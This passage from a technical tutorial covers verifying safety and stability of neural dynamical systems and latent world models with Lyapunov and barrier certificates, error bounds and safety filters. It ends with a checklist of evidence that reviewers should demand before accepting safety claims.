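For the two-neuron network, take h(x) = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 on the square from −1 to 1. With s = x₁ + x₂, the decision value after one step is

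tanh(d + 0.2s) + tanh(d − 0.2s).

This increases with d, so for each s it is smallest at d = 0.5. States in the square with d ≥ 0.5 have |s| ≤ 1.5, and the minimum occurs at |s| = 1.5, where the value is tanh(0.8) + tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.86. The next decision value is therefore at least 0.86, and the condition holds throughout C with α = 1.

The barrier certifies every state in the square with a decision value of at least 0.5. These states form a triangle with an area of 1.125, and the disc of radius 1.0 covers about 78% of it. The disc comes with a proof of convergence, but the barrier does not rule out a cycle inside the triangle.

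We can combine the two proofs, because the intersection of two forward invariant sets is forward invariant. Trajectories that start in both the triangle and the disc of radius 1.328 stay safe and converge to p. The intersection leaves out only two small corners of the triangle.

The programs that verify Lyapunov functions can also verify barriers. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, switching to another property usually means changing a few lines of code.

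*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) divides the model's state space into finitely many pieces instead of using either kind of function. Its method guarantees that the system reaches a neighbourhood of its goal in finite time. The paper describes Lyapunov methods as guaranteeing only convergence in the limit, but the box condition used for verification also gives a time bound.

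### Disturbances and model error

Suppose the real system moves from x to F(x) + w instead of F(x), where the error w has length at most δ. The error can combine outside disturbances, rounding and mistakes in the model, because the argument depends only on its size.

On the disc of radius 0.5 around p, the first neuron's pre-activation differs from its value at p, 1.915, by at most 1.4422 × 0.5 ≈ 0.721, so it stays above 1.194. The chord of tanh between 1.194 and 1.915 has slope (0.9575 − 0.8318)/0.721 ≈ 0.174, and chords from 1.915 to pre-activations above 1.194 are flatter. By symmetry, the same bound holds for the second neuron. Since W at most doubles lengths, one step multiplies the distance to p by at most 2 × 0.174 ≈ 0.35.

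F therefore takes every state in the disc to within 0.175 of p. An error of up to about 0.32 can't push the next state out of the disc, even if it occurs at every step and in the worst direction. After k steps, the distance from p is at most

0.35ᵏ × 0.5 + δ/0.65.

With δ = 0.1, for example, the state ends up within about 0.154 of p. It may not settle at a point, because the error can keep changing.

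The same calculation works for other radii:

| Radius of the disc | Lowest decision value | Error tolerated at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.208 | 0.32 |
| 0.717 | 0.901 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1.328 | 0.037 | almost none |

The tolerated error is largest where the slope of tanh reaches 1/2, which gives the radius 0.717. The real limit on the error is not much higher, because a constant push of 0.38 per step towards the separatrix moves the network from p to the other decision. On the disc of radius 1.328, the state nearest the separatrix is still only 0.052 from it after one step, so a single error of 0.053 can change the decision. The larger region is therefore the worse choice if errors are likely.

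Lutkus and colleagues prove a general version. For a Lyapunov function, the bound has the same form as the earlier one for rounding errors, with η replaced by γ, the largest model error per step anywhere in the domain. For a barrier h that changes by at most L times the distance between two states, the invariant set is the larger one where h ≥ −Lγ/α, so all of it must be free of unsafe states.

### Why test error does not give the bound

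The margin requires a limit on the error at every state of S, which a low average error does not provide. A model with an average error of 0.001 could be wrong by 0.4 on 0.25% of states. If those states lie on a common route, most trajectories may pass through them. Lutkus and colleagues define γ as a worst case, but the training losses in their cartpole example are averages over a data set, so a low loss there doesn't establish γ.

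We can turn test errors into a worst-case bound if we know how fast the error can change between test states. Suppose the model and the real system each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2. Their difference then changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.05 of a test state, and no test error exceeds 0.01, the error is at most 0.01 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.21 everywhere, which is small enough for the disc of radius 0.5. A grid needs about 200 test states to come within 0.05 of every state in a square of side 1, and about 10¹⁵ in a ten-dimensional cube of side 1.

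In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) use Gaussian process regression, which gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at each state. If the samples are noise-free, the error in μ(x) is at most σ(x)√(B² − d*), where d* comes from the data and B is the unknown function's norm, which measures how irregular the function can be. The bound covers every state in the domain, but the true error may exceed it if the value chosen for B is too small.

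Conformal calibration is a weaker alternative that uses held-out examples to bound the probability of an error. It needs fewer assumptions about the dynamics, but new cases must come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and the bound does not hold for every state.

If the system we are auditing is the recurrent network itself, we only need to account for rounding and changes in the input to get from the certified region to a safety claim. If the network is a model of another system, we also need a bound on the error between the two, and that bound is usually the weakest part of the argument.

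### Changing inputs and unsafe attractors

A small change in the input can be treated as a disturbance. Suppose an input adds b to the first neuron's pre-activation and −b to the second's, where b can take any value between −0.22 and 0.22 at each step. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so the next state changes by at most 0.22 × √2 ≈ 0.31. This is below the 0.32 that the disc of radius 0.5 tolerates, so no sequence of such inputs can push the state out of the disc.

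Larger changes can move the attractor or remove it, as a constant input of b = −0.6 does to p. One then needs a certificate for each input value, and a proof that the states reached under the old input lie in the certified region for the new one. This argument fails if the input can change again before the network settles. The safe option is to use a single set that is forward invariant under every allowed input.

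The attractor may also be unsafe. If −p represents a dangerous decision, every state in a certified region around −p provably leads to that decision. The region identifies states to avoid, but states outside it may also lead to −p.

Stability also makes an unsafe attractor harder to escape. By symmetry, the disc of radius 0.717 around −p tolerates the same errors as the one around p. If −p is the wrong decision, a controller that corrects the state by at most 0.36 per step can't move the network out of that disc, no matter how many steps it takes.

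### States inferred from observations

Sometimes we can't measure the whole state. In the two-neuron network, x₁ alone does not determine the decision, but two successive values of x₁ do, because

x₂ = (1.2x₁ − artanh(x₁′))/0.8,

where x₁′ is the first neuron's next state. Near p, an error of 0.01 in each observation can put this estimate of x₂ off by about 0.17. Applying F to get the second neuron's current state reduces the error to about 0.017, because F shrinks errors near p.

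Premise 1 then requires every state consistent with the observations to lie in S. *From Points to Sets* (2026) applies this principle to barrier functions by evaluating the barrier at the worst point of a set of possible states instead of at a single estimate.

This approach assumes that the observations limit the state to a small enough set. World models often compress images or measurements into a shorter list of numbers, the latent, and the encoder that does this may discard information that matters for safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that a perfect latent model doesn't solve the problem. One of their systems has two coordinates,

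dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = x₁ − ax₂,

and an encoder that keeps only x₁. The system is safe while H = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ is at least zero. With x₁ = 0.5 and no control input u, the latent never changes, and a barrier that depends on x₁ alone stays at 0.5. The hidden coordinate meanwhile settles at 0.5/a. For a = 0.4 this is 1.25, so H ends at −0.125 and the system is unsafe. If a is negative, x₂ can grow without limit. No monitor that uses only the latent and the control input can detect this, because a safe and an unsafe trajectory produce identical records.

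Their transfer theorem therefore subtracts two margins from the latent barrier. The first covers the latent model's error, as in Lutkus and colleagues. The second, the fiber defect, measures how much safety can vary among states with the same latent value. If the barrier is correct at one reference state for each latent value, subtracting both margins gives a lower bound on true safety.

One experiment compared two versions of a learned encoder for a cartpole, with 30 training runs each. The first was plain, and the second also had to keep the cart's position recoverable from the latent. The second version had a larger average latent-model error (1.29 compared with 0.96) but a much smaller median estimated fiber defect (0.032 compared with 0.803). The estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders in the second version and for none of the 29 usable plain encoders, so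 choosing by model error alone would have favored the wrong version. The estimates come from samples, so even the successful cases are not certified.

### How far certification of latent world models has got

For image-based models, the available guarantees are probabilistic. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested filters that replace a planner's action with braking if the action looks unsafe. A ball had to cross a small simulated maze in which a block appeared at a random position. They calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions.

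The filter that used the planner's own latent accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The latent had dropped the block's position. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, this filter never refused the hazardous action while accepting the safe one. With a separate encoder trained on safety labels, the filter accepted 2.9% of block hazards. It refused 16.1% of safe actions instead of 30.2%, and the planner reached 72% of reachable goals instead of 39%.

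The 2% limit applies to each hazardous proposal, so the risk accumulates. If misses are independent and occur at the 2% limit, the chance of accepting at least one of 35 hazardous proposals is about 50%. The calibration used random actions, but a planner proposes a different mix. The paper leaves a guarantee for the planner's actions to future work.

Proofs that cover every state exist for smaller models with measured states. Reed and colleagues restrict the encoder to a special class of convex networks. Because several full states can share one latent value, they let each latent value lead to a set of next values. They then divide the latent space into finitely many pieces and identify starting states from which the system reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region. One of their systems has 26 dimensions and a neural controller. The result depends on the assumed norm B, and it proves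 that the system reaches the goal but not that it stays there. Lutkus and colleagues study a four-state cartpole with a two-dimensional latent and a pair of vehicles that must not collide.

None of these works certifies a region of attraction for the recurrent memory of an image-based world model. The transfer theorem in *Latent Safety Filters* assumes an encoder without memory, and the paper lists recurrent encoders as an open problem. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also lists partial observability, changes in the data distribution and finding certificates at scale among the remaining gaps.

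### What a reviewer should demand

Before accepting a safety claim, a reviewer should ask for the following:

1. The exact map, including the weights, the numerical precision, every component of the state and the range of allowed inputs.
2. The attractor, with a proof that it exists to the stated precision and evidence that resting there is safe.
3. A definition of S that a program can check, with a proof that S is forward invariant. The proof should account for rounding and cover any neighbourhood of the attractor that the verifier skipped.
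4. The unsafe set, written as a condition on the full state, and a proof that S does not meet it. For a physical system, this should include the motion between steps.
5. Evidence that the system starts in S after allowing for measurement error, and a fallback for when it doesn't.
6. A bound on the error per step that holds throughout S, compared with the error that S tolerates. The reviewer should see which assumptions the bound rests on, and should not accept an average test error in its place.
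7. For a latent model, a bound on how much safety can vary among states that share a latent.
8. An attempt to refute the claim by simulating the deployed system from the edge of S with the largest allowed errors.

If the claim is probabilistic, the reviewer also needs to know whether the probability applies to a step, a run or a hazardous action, and which distribution the claim assumes.
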